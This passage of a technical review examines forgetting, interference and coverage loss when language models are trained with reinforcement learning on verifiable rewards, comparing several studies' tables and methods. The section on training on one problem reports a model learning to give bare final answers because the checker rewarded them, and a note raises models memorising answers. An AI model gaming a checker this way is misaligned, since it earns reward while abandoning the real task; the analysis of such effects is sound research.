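Qin and colleagues also ran a more informative, controlled comparison. Starting from one checkpoint, they put the same mastered problems back into training either immediately (early review) or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. They then counted how many of these problems the model solved in all 16 attempts. When the delayed problems returned, the model solved fewer of them this reliably than it did at the same step under early review, and the gap grew with the delay. Selecting problems that the model had solved by luck cannot explain the gap, because both conditions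 used the same problems. Part of the gap may come from improvement under early review, though, since even a problem the model solves 97% of the time sometimes produces a wrong rollout to learn from.

### How much success rates rose and fell

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, use success rates instead of right-or-wrong labels. They define endogenous forgetting as the erosion of earlier abilities when the learning algorithm itself changes what the model effectively trains on, even though the dataset stays the same. This happens because only problems with both right and wrong rollouts produce updates, and those problems change as the model improves. The model's answers to each problem also change.

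For each test problem, Shen and colleagues compare the success rate at the start, at the best checkpoint so far and now. Averaged over all problems,

attained gain = best − start

unrecovered loss = best − now

The gain minus the loss equals the net change in pass@1.

The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If a problem had a steady 50% success rate, the highest of ten checkpoint estimates, each based on 160 answers, would be about 6 percentage points too high on average. That is as large as some of the losses Shen and colleagues report. To correct for this, they split the answers in half, choose the best checkpoint using one half and estimate its success rate from the other. On average, this method can understate the loss but cannot overstate it.

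The table shows results for ordinary GRPO on held-out problems, with gains and losses in percentage points. Knights and Knaves are logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. In the cryptarithms, letters stand for digits in a sum.

| Problems | Model | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-3B | 17.2 | 9.6 | 63.6 → 54.0 |
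| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.1 | 7.7 | 60.2 → 42.7 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 28.2 | 17.5 | 77.3 → 68.8 |
| Programming | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 38.7 | 7.9 | 84.8 → 70.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 30.6 | 6.3 | 85.8 → 80.0 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 45.8 | 9.1 | 80.8 → 69.8 |
| Knights and Knaves | Qwen2.5-3B | 92.6 | 5.7 | 76.4 → 98.0 |
| Cryptarithms | Qwen2.5-3B | 31.5 | 0.2 | 22.4 → 31.8 |

Losses offset more than half of the gains in mathematics and about a fifth in programming. On problems in the training set, losses also built up in mathematics but stayed small in programming. Coverage rose on both kinds of puzzle.

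The cryptarithm run shows how a small loss in accuracy can stop learning. Its final pass@1 and pass@64 were both 31.8%, so the model solved some puzzles every time and the rest never. Progress largely stopped within 150 steps, and the share of training puzzles with both right and wrong rollouts fell to zero. The unrecovered loss in accuracy was only 0.2 points. When a puzzle's success rate drops from 2% to zero, its pass@1 falls by only 2 points, but its pass@64 falls from about 73% to zero.

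The same difference in scale makes it difficult to tell whether models lose harder problems more often. Shen and colleagues grouped problems by the initial success rate of Qwen2.5-3B. In mathematics and programming, the largest losses were on problems that started between 10% and 25%, not on the hardest ones. In Knights and Knaves, the largest losses were on puzzles that started at 0%, where the model could lose only what it had learned during training. A problem that starts at 2% and never improves cannot lose more than 2 percentage points, so measuring losses in points gives little weight to the losses that reduce coverage most.

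Qin and colleagues instead counted complete losses, using 64 answers per problem. Among 292 validation problems that the base model solved sometimes but no more than half the time, GRPO raised 40.8% above an 80% success rate and left 11.0% with no correct answers. Some of these losses may be noise, since a model with a steady success rate of 1 in 64 on a problem fails all 64 attempts 37% of the time.

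### The same answers in a different order

Shen and colleagues tested whether the shift during training causes forgetting. They saved the correct answers with positive advantages from GRPO runs and used them for supervised training of the base model. They trained one copy on the answers in the order the GRPO run had produced them and another on the same answers in random order, keeping everything else the same.

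The ordered copy had a larger unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and subject. For Qwen2.5-3B in mathematics, the ordered copy lost 7.9 points and had a pass@64 of 51.9%, while the shuffled copy lost 3.6 points and had a pass@64 of 59.4%. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in programming, the ordered copy lost 12.4 points and the shuffled copy lost 4.3. The ordered copies also reached higher peaks, but this doesn't explain their larger losses. In the mathematics example, the ordered copy lost about half of its attained gain, while the shuffled copy lost about a quarter.

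GRPO stops updating on a problem once every rollout in its group is correct, which might explain why solved problems are later lost. Shen and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with correct answers from those groups included. The ordered copies still lost more in all six cases, so the missing updates cannot be the whole cause. Mixing earlier correct answers back into training also reduced losses in seven of eight RL settings.

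The experiment shows that data order alone can cause forgetting, but not how much of the forgetting in GRPO comes from order, partly because the supervised runs used a learning rate at least ten times as high. It also doesn't separate interference from sharpening, because shuffling changes when each problem appears and also mixes the varied answers from early in the run with the more uniform ones from later. Keeping the problems in order and shuffling only the answers to each problem would help separate the two effects.

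### Entering and leaving the solvable set

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues tracked losses of coverage directly in the 20-epoch run described earlier. They sampled 256 answers to each of 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench, and counted a problem as solved if at least one answer was correct. The base model solved 711 and failed the other 265.

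| | After 2 epochs | After 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Newly solvable, out of 265 | 70 | 38 |
| with at least 2 correct answers | 27 | 17 |
| with at least 5 correct answers | 3 | 3 |

By epoch 20, the model had also lost 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve. The base model had answered 91 of these correctly at least twice and 32 at least five times. The net loss was 114 problems, or 11.7% of the total.

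The label "solvable" is noisy when correct answers are rare. If a problem has c correct answers among the 512 from two evaluations and its success rate did not change, the probability that all c fall in the later evaluation is

C(256, c) / C(512, c)

This is 50% for one correct answer, 25% for two, 3.1% for five and 0.7% for seven. Yuan and colleagues therefore treat a single success as weak evidence and five or more as fairly strong.

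The imbalance between gains and losses is stronger evidence of real change than any single problem. Of the 190 problems that changed status by epoch 20, 152 were losses. Without real change, a problem would be equally likely to enter or leave the solvable set, so the expected number of losses would be about 95, with a standard deviation of about 7 if the problems varied independently.

The gains are less certain. If 60 problems each had five correct answers across the two evaluations combined, chance alone would put all five in the later evaluation for about two of them, so three newly solvable problems with at least five correct answers are not many. Over six checkpoints, 134 of the 265 problems were solvable at least once, and 68 were solvable at two or more checkpoints in a row. But a problem with a steady success rate of 0.3% has about a 54% chance of at least one correct answer in 256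 attempts, so it could easily fail the base evaluation and then pass several later ones. Four problems reached seven or more correct answers at some checkpoint, and these are the best candidates for real gains.

Marking may also have affected the counts. By these counts, the base model's coverage of OlympiadBench was about 71%, but it was 78.5% in the main results, where any correct boxed answer counts. The tracking data therefore probably used stricter marking. If so, some problems may have become solvable only because the model learned to present its answer properly. Better presentation would also hide some of the losses.

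### Easier problems that ended near zero

Yuan and colleagues counted gains and losses on held-out problems. Cheng and colleagues examined the training problems, including those mentioned earlier whose success rates fell from 30 to 60% to near zero. They compared runs with 8 and 128 rollouts per problem at the same total number of rollouts, so the 128-rollout run made fewer updates. With 8 rollouts, some problems ended with success rates near one and others near zero, while the final rates were more even with 128. On the hard training set, 128 rollouts left fewer problems completely unsolved, while 8 rollouts mostly improved a subset.

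Cheng and colleagues infer interference by comparing language models with a bandit whose problems share no parameters. For the bandit, their theory predicts that many small updates work better than a few precise ones. The language models instead did better with more rollouts and fewer updates. The researchers attribute this difference to updates for one problem disturbing others, and they argue that more rollouts spread each update more evenly across the problems.

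The two-context bandit described earlier offers some support, because more rollouts reduced the hard problem's losses relative to the easy one's gains. A larger group is more likely to include a correct answer to the hard problem, and so to produce an update that counteracts those losses.

Two features of the comparison allow explanations other than interference. First, Cheng and colleagues raised the learning rate with the square root of the total batch size. If both runs used the same number of problems per batch, the 128-rollout run had a learning rate four times as high but made one-sixteenth as many updates, so the sum of its learning rates over all updates was a quarter of the 8-rollout run's. Its success rates may have stayed more even partly because the model changed less. Second, if they took the success rates from the training rollouts, a problem with a true rate of 30% would appear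 as zero in about 6% of groups of eight, but almost never in a group of 128. Retraining the model on some of the failed problems alone would test the interference explanation more directly.

### Unsolved problems and the spread of lost variety

Problems the model has never solved provide a cleaner test, because their own rewards produce no updates. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, used this test to compare RL with plain sampling. They recorded every answer a model wrote to its training problems during RL and sampled the same number from the unchanged base model. For ten epochs with 16 rollouts per problem, for example, they drew 160 base-model answers per problem. They did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on two mathematics datasets, with 7,500 and 3,840 problems.

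At first, the model in training solved new problems faster than the base model did, but later it fell behind. By the end, it had found a correct answer to fewer problems than the base model had. It had also tried fewer different final answers on problems that were still unsolved.

If problems did not affect one another, the model would keep answering each unsolved problem as the base model does, and the two counts of solved problems would match apart from sampling noise. Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety in answers to solved problems spreads to unsolved ones. Their recipe included a penalty for drifting from the base model, but that would tend to restore the lost variety.

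The same argument applies to the early lead, although Song and colleagues do not interpret the lead this way. A problem counts as solved at its first correct answer, so its own updates cannot have helped it get there sooner. The early lead therefore suggests positive transfer from other problems, and the later shortfall suggests that negative effects came to outweigh it.

The count of different answers is weaker evidence than the count of solved problems, because a model that makes fewer arithmetic slips also produces fewer different wrong answers, which is an improvement. The two sets of unsolved problems may also differ, since training and plain sampling do not solve exactly the same problems. Comparing only the problems that neither solved would remove that difference.

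Song and colleagues' comparison suggests that updates for other problems cause the losses, but the intervals between evaluations are too long to identify which problems or kinds of problem are responsible. In the run that Yuan and colleagues tracked, one epoch contained about 56 updates, which together covered nearly all of the 7,500 training problems. If a problem left the solvable set between two epochs, training on almost any of the others could have caused it. Tracking shows that models lose specific problems while gaining others, but finding out whether easy problems cause those losses requires changing which problems the model trains on.

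## Experiments that control the difficulty of training problems

The most direct test of whether easy problems hold back hard ones is to change only the training set. Qu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 256 hard problems, none of which the base model had solved in 128 attempts. They compared training on the hard problems alone with training on mixtures of the same problems and easier ones.

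### Adding easy problems to a hard set

Adding 256 problems that the base model solved about 30% of the time sped up early progress on the hard problems. Pass@32 on the hard problems then levelled off, while in the run with only hard problems it kept rising and ended higher. When the added problems had a success rate of about 60%, the model solved even fewer of the hard ones.

The table gives final scores in percent. The hard problems are the ones in the training set, and AIME 2025 is a held-out test.

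| Training set | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 77.3 |
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 81.4 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 82.5 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 83.8 |

The hard-only run controls for lack of signal. The hard problems supplied a little signal, since the base model had a pass@16 of 7.4% on fresh attempts. Based on its scores, roughly 4% of groups of eight attempts would have contained a correct answer at the start. That was enough for the hard-only run to reach a pass@16 equivalent to about 84 of the 256 problems, compared with about 61 for the equal mixture. Lack of signal alone cannot explain this gap, because both runs started from the same model and used the same hard problems.

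Mixing also reduces how often the model practises each hard problem, which would slow learning even without interference. Qu and colleagues list a single run length of 1,000 steps. If all the runs had that length and drew problems evenly, the hard problems supplied half of the rollouts in the equal mixture and about a fifth in the mixture with 1,000 easy problems. If less practice were the only effect, the equal mixture would follow the learning curve from training on hard problems alone, but take twice as many steps. It would therefore start more slowly and still be rising at the end. Instead, the equal mixture started faster and then levelled off. The fast start suggests positive transfer from the easy problems, and the plateau suggests that negative interference later outweighed it.

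Dilution better explains the result for the mixture with 1,000 easy problems. The model trained on this mixture had a slightly higher pass@16 on the hard set than the model trained on the equal mixture, but its pass@1 was only about a quarter as high. It could still solve about as many hard problems within 16 attempts, but it was much less likely to solve them on any single attempt, as expected if each hard problem came up too rarely in training for the model to consolidate its first successes.

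Each increase in the number of easy problems mixed in with the hard ones raised accuracy on AIME, whereas training on the hard problems alone raised it by only 1.5 points. Much of what the model learned from the hard problems was therefore probably specific to those 256 problems. It may even have memorised some answers, since the checker ignores the reasoning. If easy problems only made memorising harder, part of the apparent interference would be harmless. But memorising cannot explain everything the model learned, because hard-only training also raised pass@16 on HMMT 2025, a harder competition test, from 53.0% to 63.8%. Qu and colleagues give one score for each training set, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown.

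### One easy problem and one hard one

To see the effect more clearly, Qu and colleagues reduced the training set to one hard problem and one easy problem. When they trained on the hard problem alone, the model often received no reward until it happened to succeed once, and then improved quickly. They then added either the easy problem whose text was most similar to the hard problem's or the one whose text was least similar. They measured similarity by the cosine between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. The base model solved the two easy problems about equally often.

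With the unrelated problem in the batch, the model soon mastered the easy problem but took much longer to learn the hard one than when it trained on the hard problem alone. According to the study's main text, the related problem slightly sped up learning on the hard problem, but according to a figure caption, the model needed many more steps than with the hard problem alone. The two accounts agree only that the related problem was less harmful than the unrelated one, so the result is weak evidence of positive transfer.

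An advantage of this design over the larger mixtures is that it isolates the easy problem's effect on the hard one. The hard problem produces no update until the model first solves it, so any earlier change in the model's chance of solving it must come from the easy problem. If the model gets the easy problem right in all eight rollouts before then, updates stop and the hard problem's success rate stops changing. This closely matches the approach to a saddle point in the bandit of Schaul and colleagues. Qu and colleagues also plotted success against the number of rollouts spent on the hard problem, which accounts for the dilution that affects the larger mixtures.

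With so few problems, luck has a large influence on the result. If two runs have the same small, constant probability of success on each attempt, there is about a 50% chance that one will take at least three times as long as the other to reach its first success. A single slow run could therefore be bad luck, and only repeated runs with each pair could rule that out.

Embedding similarity is also an indirect measure of how training on one problem affects another. Two geometry questions with similar wording can need different methods, while two questions about different subjects can need the same algebra. The study of unlearnable problems found that even problems written to require the same strategy often had quite different gradients. An experiment with one related and one unrelated problem cannot show that similarity caused a difference in interference, since the two problems may also differ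 in answer length or format. To test whether similar text predicts less interference, researchers could repeat the experiment with many easy problems and measure how one update on each changes the log-probability of a known solution to the hard problem.

### Larger mixtures and held-out problems

Cheng and colleagues made a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and judged mixing more favourably. They used three training sets of 5,000 problems each. One was all hard, one was half hard and half easy, and one was half hard, a quarter easy and a quarter very easy (solved 60 to 90% of the time).

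Training on hard problems alone greatly reduced performance on easy and very easy ones. Replacing half of the hard problems with easy ones prevented most of this decline but slightly reduced performance on hard problems. Adding very easy problems did not help and sometimes reduced performance on both easy and hard ones.

In both studies, training only on hard problems gave the best results on hard problems, and adding easier problems lowered performance on them. The studies differ mainly in the size of this drop, which several differences in their designs could explain.

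| | Qu and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems in the hard-only set | 256 | 5,000 |
| Hard problems in the mixtures | 256 | 2,500 |
| Problems used to measure performance on hard ones | the training problems | held-out problems |
| Rollouts per problem | 8 | 8 or 64 |
| Entropy bonus and penalty for drifting from the base model | none | none |

The most important difference is probably which problems they tested. A model that trains repeatedly on the same 256 problems can learn a great deal that applies only to them, so easy problems that compete for updates can greatly reduce its gains. Performance on held-out hard problems improves only through learning that carries over to them. If training only on hard problems improves that performance slightly, mixing in easy problems can't reduce the gain by much.

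The difficulty cut-offs explain little, since both studies defined hard problems as those with no correct answer in 128 attempts and used similar ranges for easy ones. However, they measured difficulty with different models, so the same problem could be hard in one study and easy in the other. Regularisation explains even less, because neither study used an entropy bonus (a reward for varied word choices) or a drift penalty in its mixtures.

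The number of rollouts could matter more, because larger groups let hard problems counteract interference more often. If a model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, about 4% of groups of eight rollouts contain a correct answer, compared with 27% of groups of 64. Larger groups did better at high computing budgets in all of Cheng and colleagues' tests except the one on very easy problems, but less noisy updates could also explain this.

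The half-easy mixture contained only half as many hard problems, which could explain the small drop on hard problems without interference. The mixture in which very easy problems replaced half of the easy ones had the same 2,500 hard problems, so any further loss on hard problems could not have come from having fewer of them. The very easy problems may have done harm, or the model may have lost the benefit of the easy problems they replaced. A third mixture, with only 2,500 hard and 1,250 easy problems, would distinguish these explanations.

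Training on hard problems evidently also interferes with easy ones. The hard-only training set contained no easy problems, so the drops in accuracy on them must have come from updates made for hard problems. These drops were much larger than the drop that easy problems caused on hard ones, although accuracy on easy problems also starts much higher.

### Updating on problems with a given number of successes

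Chen and colleagues, whose 20-epoch run supplied the counts of gained and lost problems, selected problems by difficulty during training instead of beforehand. They sampled eight rollouts for every problem as usual, but each of their four runs updated the model only on problems with a set number of correct rollouts, which was 0, 1, 4 or 8. A problem could therefore move in and out of the selected group as the model changed.

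On two difficult benchmarks, training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's. Training only on problems with more successes lowered it, and the losses tended to grow with the number of successes. Chen and colleagues conclude that RLVR reduces coverage through overtraining, in which the model keeps updating on problems whose pass@256 is already close to 1. These updates cannot add coverage, but they continue to concentrate probability on a few solutions.

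This explains why updates on solved problems do not improve coverage, but it does not fully explain why they do harm. Sharpening toward correct answers cannot lower pass@256 on the problem where it happens, and the losses were on benchmark problems that were not used in training. If updates on solved problems caused those losses, training on some problems must have harmed performance on others. That would be negative interference in the strict sense, although Chen and colleagues call it overtraining. The two accounts are compatible, since sharpening on solved problems could spread to other problems.

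It is less clear from the experiment whether the number of successes is what matters, because the four runs also differed in how much they rewarded and penalised answers. The runs used a variant of REINFORCE instead of GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and gave correct answers a reduced weight. A group of eight wrong answers therefore still produces an update, unlike in GRPO, and that update consists entirely of penalties. If the weight for correct answers was 0.3, the value the study gives for its own method, the total weights in a group before any baseline would be as follows.

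| Correct rollouts | Total reward weight | Total penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 8 of 8 | 2.4 | 0 |

Runs with more reward and less penalty tended to lose more coverage. Penalties can increase coverage by moving probability away from common wrong answers, which makes the model's answers more varied. This variety can raise pass@256 even on problems where the model is only guessing.

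A calculation suggests that more varied answers could account for much of the gain in the zero-success run. The log-probability gradients of a model's answers to a problem average to zero, so penalising wrong answers moves the parameters, on average, in the same direction as rewarding correct ones. The effect is weaker by a factor of p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate. At p = 1%, penalising eight wrong answers gives about 8% of the average push from rewarding one correct answer at full weight. The rest of the update depends on which wrong answers the model happened to write. It is therefore unclear whether the model made much progress on the unsolved training problems or mainly began to give more varied answers. A fairer test would use the same mix of rewards and penalties for easy and hard problems.

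The runs also differed in the amount of training. The share of nearly solved problems quadrupled in the ordinary run, so the number of problems available to each restricted run probably changed considerably during training. Chen and colleagues report one run for each method. Comparing checkpoints that had moved equally far from the base model would help separate the effect of the kind of update from the effect of the amount.

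### Whether one success in eight means a problem is solved

The overtraining argument rests on the assumption that if one rollout in eight is correct, pass@256 has no room left to rise. This is wrong when the correct rollout was a lucky success on a problem with a true success rate of 0.1%. Pass@256 for that problem is only about 23%, and it would reach about 92% if the success rate rose to 1%. How often such lucky successes occur depends on how many problems this hard are in the training set.

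If all success rates between 0 and 1 were equally common, a problem solved once in eight attempts would have an expected pass@256 of 99.9%. The expected value can be lower when most problems are very hard. Suppose 90% of the problems have a success rate of 0.1% and the rest have a rate of 12.5%. A harder problem yields exactly one success in eight attempts only 0.8% of the time, compared with 39% for an easier one. Because the harder problems are so common, they would still account for about 15% of the groups with one success, and the average pass@256 across all such groups would be about 88%.

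The claim is therefore reasonable for Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which the model already got most of its training rollouts right after five epochs. It would be a poor guide for Qu and colleagues' hard set, where the average success rate was 0.6% and almost every early success must have come from a problem the model seldom solved. Under GRPO, a model can learn directly from such problems only through groups with at least one success. Skipping those groups would remove the updates most likely to add coverage.

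The opposite error is more common. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@256 of almost 1 on that problem, but it fails all eight rollouts 66% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the zero-success group contains many such problems. Their best-performing restricted run therefore included problems that the model could sometimes solve.

The reverse experiment removed updates on problems with many successes and kept the rest. The table gives scores in percent for the same variant of REINFORCE.

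| Training | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | Minerva, pass@1 | Minerva, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| All problems, 20 epochs | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| All problems, stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| No updates on 8 of 8, 20 epochs | 36.5 | 77.6 | 32.6 | 80.2 |
| No updates on 6 to 8 of 8, 20 epochs | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 |

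Removing updates on problems with eight correct rollouts prevented most of the lost coverage on both benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, the loss shrank from about 32 problems to about six. This is what one would expect if updates on solved problems harmed others, and the evidence comes from an intervention rather than a correlation.

However, stopping after five epochs worked almost as well. Its OlympiadBench scores were within 0.2 points of those from 20 epochs without updates on fully solved problems. That is less than the 0.9-point difference between two pass@256 scores that the study reports for ordinary training with this method. Removing updates may therefore have helped simply because the model changed less. Skipping every group with at least six successes gave a slightly better combination of accuracy and coverage on OlympiadBench than stopping early.

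GRPO also lost coverage in the same study, even though it makes no updates on fully solved problems, so updates on those problems cannot be the only cause. Under GRPO, the harm would have to come from problems with some wrong rollouts, including those the model solves in six or seven of eight rollouts.

### Leaving hard problems out

Two other studies suggest that hard problems interfere with learning from the rest. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) divides the MATH training set by how many of eight answers the base model got right. Easy problems had eight correct answers, hard ones none, and medium ones between one and seven. The researchers trained three models on each group with GRPO, using the same total number of rollouts. The table gives average pass@1 over five mathematics tests, in percent.

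| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Easy | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Medium | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |

Training on medium problems gave all three models their best average score. Easy problems gave smaller gains for the two Qwen models, and hard problems gave almost none. The study concludes that very hard problems can damage existing abilities, but the damage in this experiment was slight. Training only on hard problems lowered the larger Qwen model's average by 0.7 points and the DeepSeek model's by 1.6, while the smaller Qwen model's rose by one point.

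Lack of signal could explain most of the poor results for hard problems, since the model would have failed all eight rollouts on most of them at first. The researchers intended to exclude problems with no successes, but a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will still fail all eight rollouts 92% of the time.

The advantage of medium problems over the full set is also uncertain. It was only 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points for the three models, and a single AIME 2024 problem changes the five-test average by 0.7 points. The study also reports two different accuracies on AMC, another competition test, for the smaller Qwen model trained on the full set, 50.8% in one place and 41.0% in another. It defines "medium" inconsistently too, in one place as problems solved at least once in eight attempts and in another as those solved one to seven times. Under the first definition, the medium group is the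 full set without the hard problems, so leaving out hard problems did little harm and perhaps a little good.

In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) reached a similar result with smaller models. They used the MATH dataset's difficulty levels, which run from 1 to 5 and do not depend on the model being trained. After brief supervised training, they ran GRPO with four rollouts per problem on either Levels 1 to 3 or all five levels. They scored one greedy answer to each of 2,680 held-out problems.

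| Model | Trained on Levels 1 to 3 | Trained on Levels 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.9% | 47.0% |

Training on the easier set worked as well as training on the full set for the largest model and better for the other two, and it took about 45% as many steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better on the harder problems after training on the easier set. The results by subject imply accuracies of about 33% on Level 4 and 19% on Level 5, compared with 30% and 16% after training on the full set. The study's text gives lower figures for both levels, with gaps of similar size. On Levels 1 and 2, the model did slightly better after training on the full set.

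Both training sets contained all the problems from Levels 1 to 3, and the models went through each set once. The full set only added harder problems, so a lower score after training on it suggests that the added updates did harm. Yadav and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a random 45% of the full set. It scored lower than after training on the full set, which shows that the easier set's advantage did not come from shorter training. But the random sample contained fewer than half of the easier problems, so this control does not show that hard problems were the cause.

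The reward scheme also complicates the result. Yadav and colleagues gave 8 points for a correct answer to a Level 5 problem and 3 for a correct answer to a Level 1 problem, intending hard problems to provide a stronger signal. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation as usual, most of that difference disappears, because multiplying all the rewards for a problem by the same number does not change the advantages. Answers that the checker could not read received −6, a larger penalty than any readable wrong answer received. A hard problem with no correct answers could therefore still produce an update that taught the model only to present its answers readably.

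The decline may also depend on the training method. Most of the runs trained only a small set of added LoRA weights. When Yadav and colleagues trained all the parameters of the smallest model, the two training sets gave similar accuracy, which weakens the case that hard problems reliably do harm.

These results are compatible with those of Qu and colleagues because the studies measured different things. An easy training set can give the best average accuracy on held-out problems while the model stops improving on the hardest training problems. In the experiments of Qu and colleagues, for example, adding easy problems raised AIME accuracy but lowered performance on the hard set. Neither of the other two studies measured coverage, the number of problems the model can solve in hundreds of attempts, so the training set that gave the best results in either study could still have reduced coverage.

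### Training on one problem at a time

A second experiment in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* gives the clearest evidence that training on one problem can damage performance on others. The researchers took ten problems from each difficulty group and trained a separate copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on each problem, so any real change in a copy's performance on other problems must come from the single problem it was trained on. The base model scored 64.0% on MATH-500.

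| Training problem | Average MATH-500 score over ten runs | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.3% | 65.0% | 68.6% |
| Medium | 67.3% | 64.6% | 72.0% |
| Hard | 63.5% | 48.0% | 71.4% |

Training on an easy or medium problem never lowered the score. Three of the hard problems never produced a reward, and training on them left the score within about a point of the base model's. Of the seven hard problems that did, four raised the score and three lowered it, one of them by 16 points, or 80 problems. That drop is far too large to be noise, and it shows that updates for one problem can lower the success rate on many others.

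The researchers traced the effect of one harmful problem, a geometry question with the answer 40. The model sometimes wrote only the final answer, without any reasoning, and the checker rewarded it. Over 58 steps, the average length of its test answers fell from 511 tokens to 46. MATH-500 accuracy fell from 65.0% to 48.4%, and most of the drop in length came before the drop in accuracy. The model had learned from one problem to skip the reasoning, and it then did so on problems that required it. The Qwen models that stopped writing code had also carried a habit rewarded on one kind of problem over to another, where it did harm.

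Some problems were hard only because of faults in the data. In one, a person takes nine pills a day for 14 days, and the question asks for the total cost. The model correctly answered $574, but the answer key gave $41, the cost for one day. In another, the model answered 18.00 and the key had 18. Problems that a model always fails will tend to include such faults, and rewarding the listed answer may teach the model to reason badly. This could also explain some of the damage attributed to hard problems in other experiments.

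Training on one problem for 58 steps also exaggerates its influence. In an ordinary batch, updates from many other problems, most of which reward careful reasoning, would tend to counteract a shortcut that works on one problem. The harmful runs therefore show how much harm a problem can do when trained on alone, but not how much it does in a normal mixture.

The experiment also leaves out the most direct test of easy problems, which is whether training on one makes the model worse at hard problems. When the researchers split the MATH-500 problems by difficulty, they omitted the hard ones because every run scored zero on them. A model that solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts will usually fail on a single attempt, whether or not training has made it worse. Sampling several hundred answers to each hard problem, before and after training on one easy problem, would show whether the training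 had reduced the model's chance of solving it.

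## Training in sequence and catastrophic forgetting

The damage one training problem does to another is easiest to see when the damaged problem is no longer in the training set. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the addition facts that involve the number one, and then the facts that involve two. Early in training on the twos, the network stopped answering the ones correctly. They called this catastrophic interference, though most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

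### What sequences and mixtures share

The first-order influence formula applies to training in sequence as well as to training on a mixture, since an update can make an old answer less likely whether or not the old problem is still in the training set. If performance on a problem declines during training on a mixture, later updates from that problem counteract the decline. Training in sequence lacks this correction because the old problem no longer produces updates.

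The two-problem bandit with one shared weight shows how much this matters. Suppose the learner starts at 50% on both problems and trains on one at a time, following the exact gradient. This calculation is not in the sources.

| Stage | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| Train on problem 1 alone until it reaches 95% | 95% | 19% |
| Train on problem 2 alone until it reaches 95% | 68% | 95% |
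| Continue until problem 2 reaches 99.9% | 22% | 99.9% |

If the learner trains on both problems together from the same start, both success rates rise steadily and neither ever falls.

A group with no correct rollouts produces no update, so a problem can be in the mixture without the model training on it. Shen and colleagues therefore distinguish endogenous forgetting, described earlier, from exogenous forgetting, which occurs when someone sets the order of the tasks.

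Problems with all-correct groups also drop out of the updates, but they return as soon as a decline produces a wrong rollout. A problem whose solve rate is falling toward zero drops out more often the lower the rate gets. Mixing problems should therefore give much more protection to those the model often solves than to those it seldom solves.

### Forgetting within a single video game

*On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) connected forgetting to the plateaus that Schaul and colleagues had described. It tested whether learning one part of a game could damage play in another part. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent got stuck at a score of about 6,600. The researchers then trained a copy that began every episode where the original had stalled. The copy had its own parameters, so its learning could not harm the original's play in the earlier rooms.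 It reached scores of up to 14,500. The original's stored experience already included play beyond the point where it stalled, so a failure to explore does not explain the plateau.

Over the whole set of Atari games, adding a second agent of this kind improved the median score by 25%. Training the original agent for twice as long improved it by 3.3%, and doubling the size of its network as well improved it by 7.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the second agent, which starts each episode with the points already won and trains only on the new part of the game. A single network trained from both starting points would be a better control.

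Fedus and colleagues also measured interference directly. They divided each game into segments by score, trained on one segment and checked the errors in the agent's reward predictions for the others. In Pong, training on one segment usually reduced the errors on the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors on all the others. In Breakout, training on later segments harmed earlier ones more than the reverse.

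These agents learn to predict rewards, so we can infer little about RLVR from the numbers. But in RLVR too, interference can hold back learning on what looks like a single task, and it can be positive or negative depending on the task. In games, an agent that forgets the first room also can't reach the second to practise it, whereas in RLVR a language model receives every prompt however badly it did on the others.

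### One mathematics problem after another

In the closest test in RLVR, *ReSI-Math* trained three Qwen3-VL models, which accept both text and images and have 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on one problem at a time. For each model, the researchers assembled a pool of candidate problems and chose one that the model solved about half the time and gave many different answers to. They trained on that problem alone for up to 700 steps, with 16 rollouts per step and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They then kept the checkpoint that scored best on 192 development problems, measured the pool again and picked the next problem.

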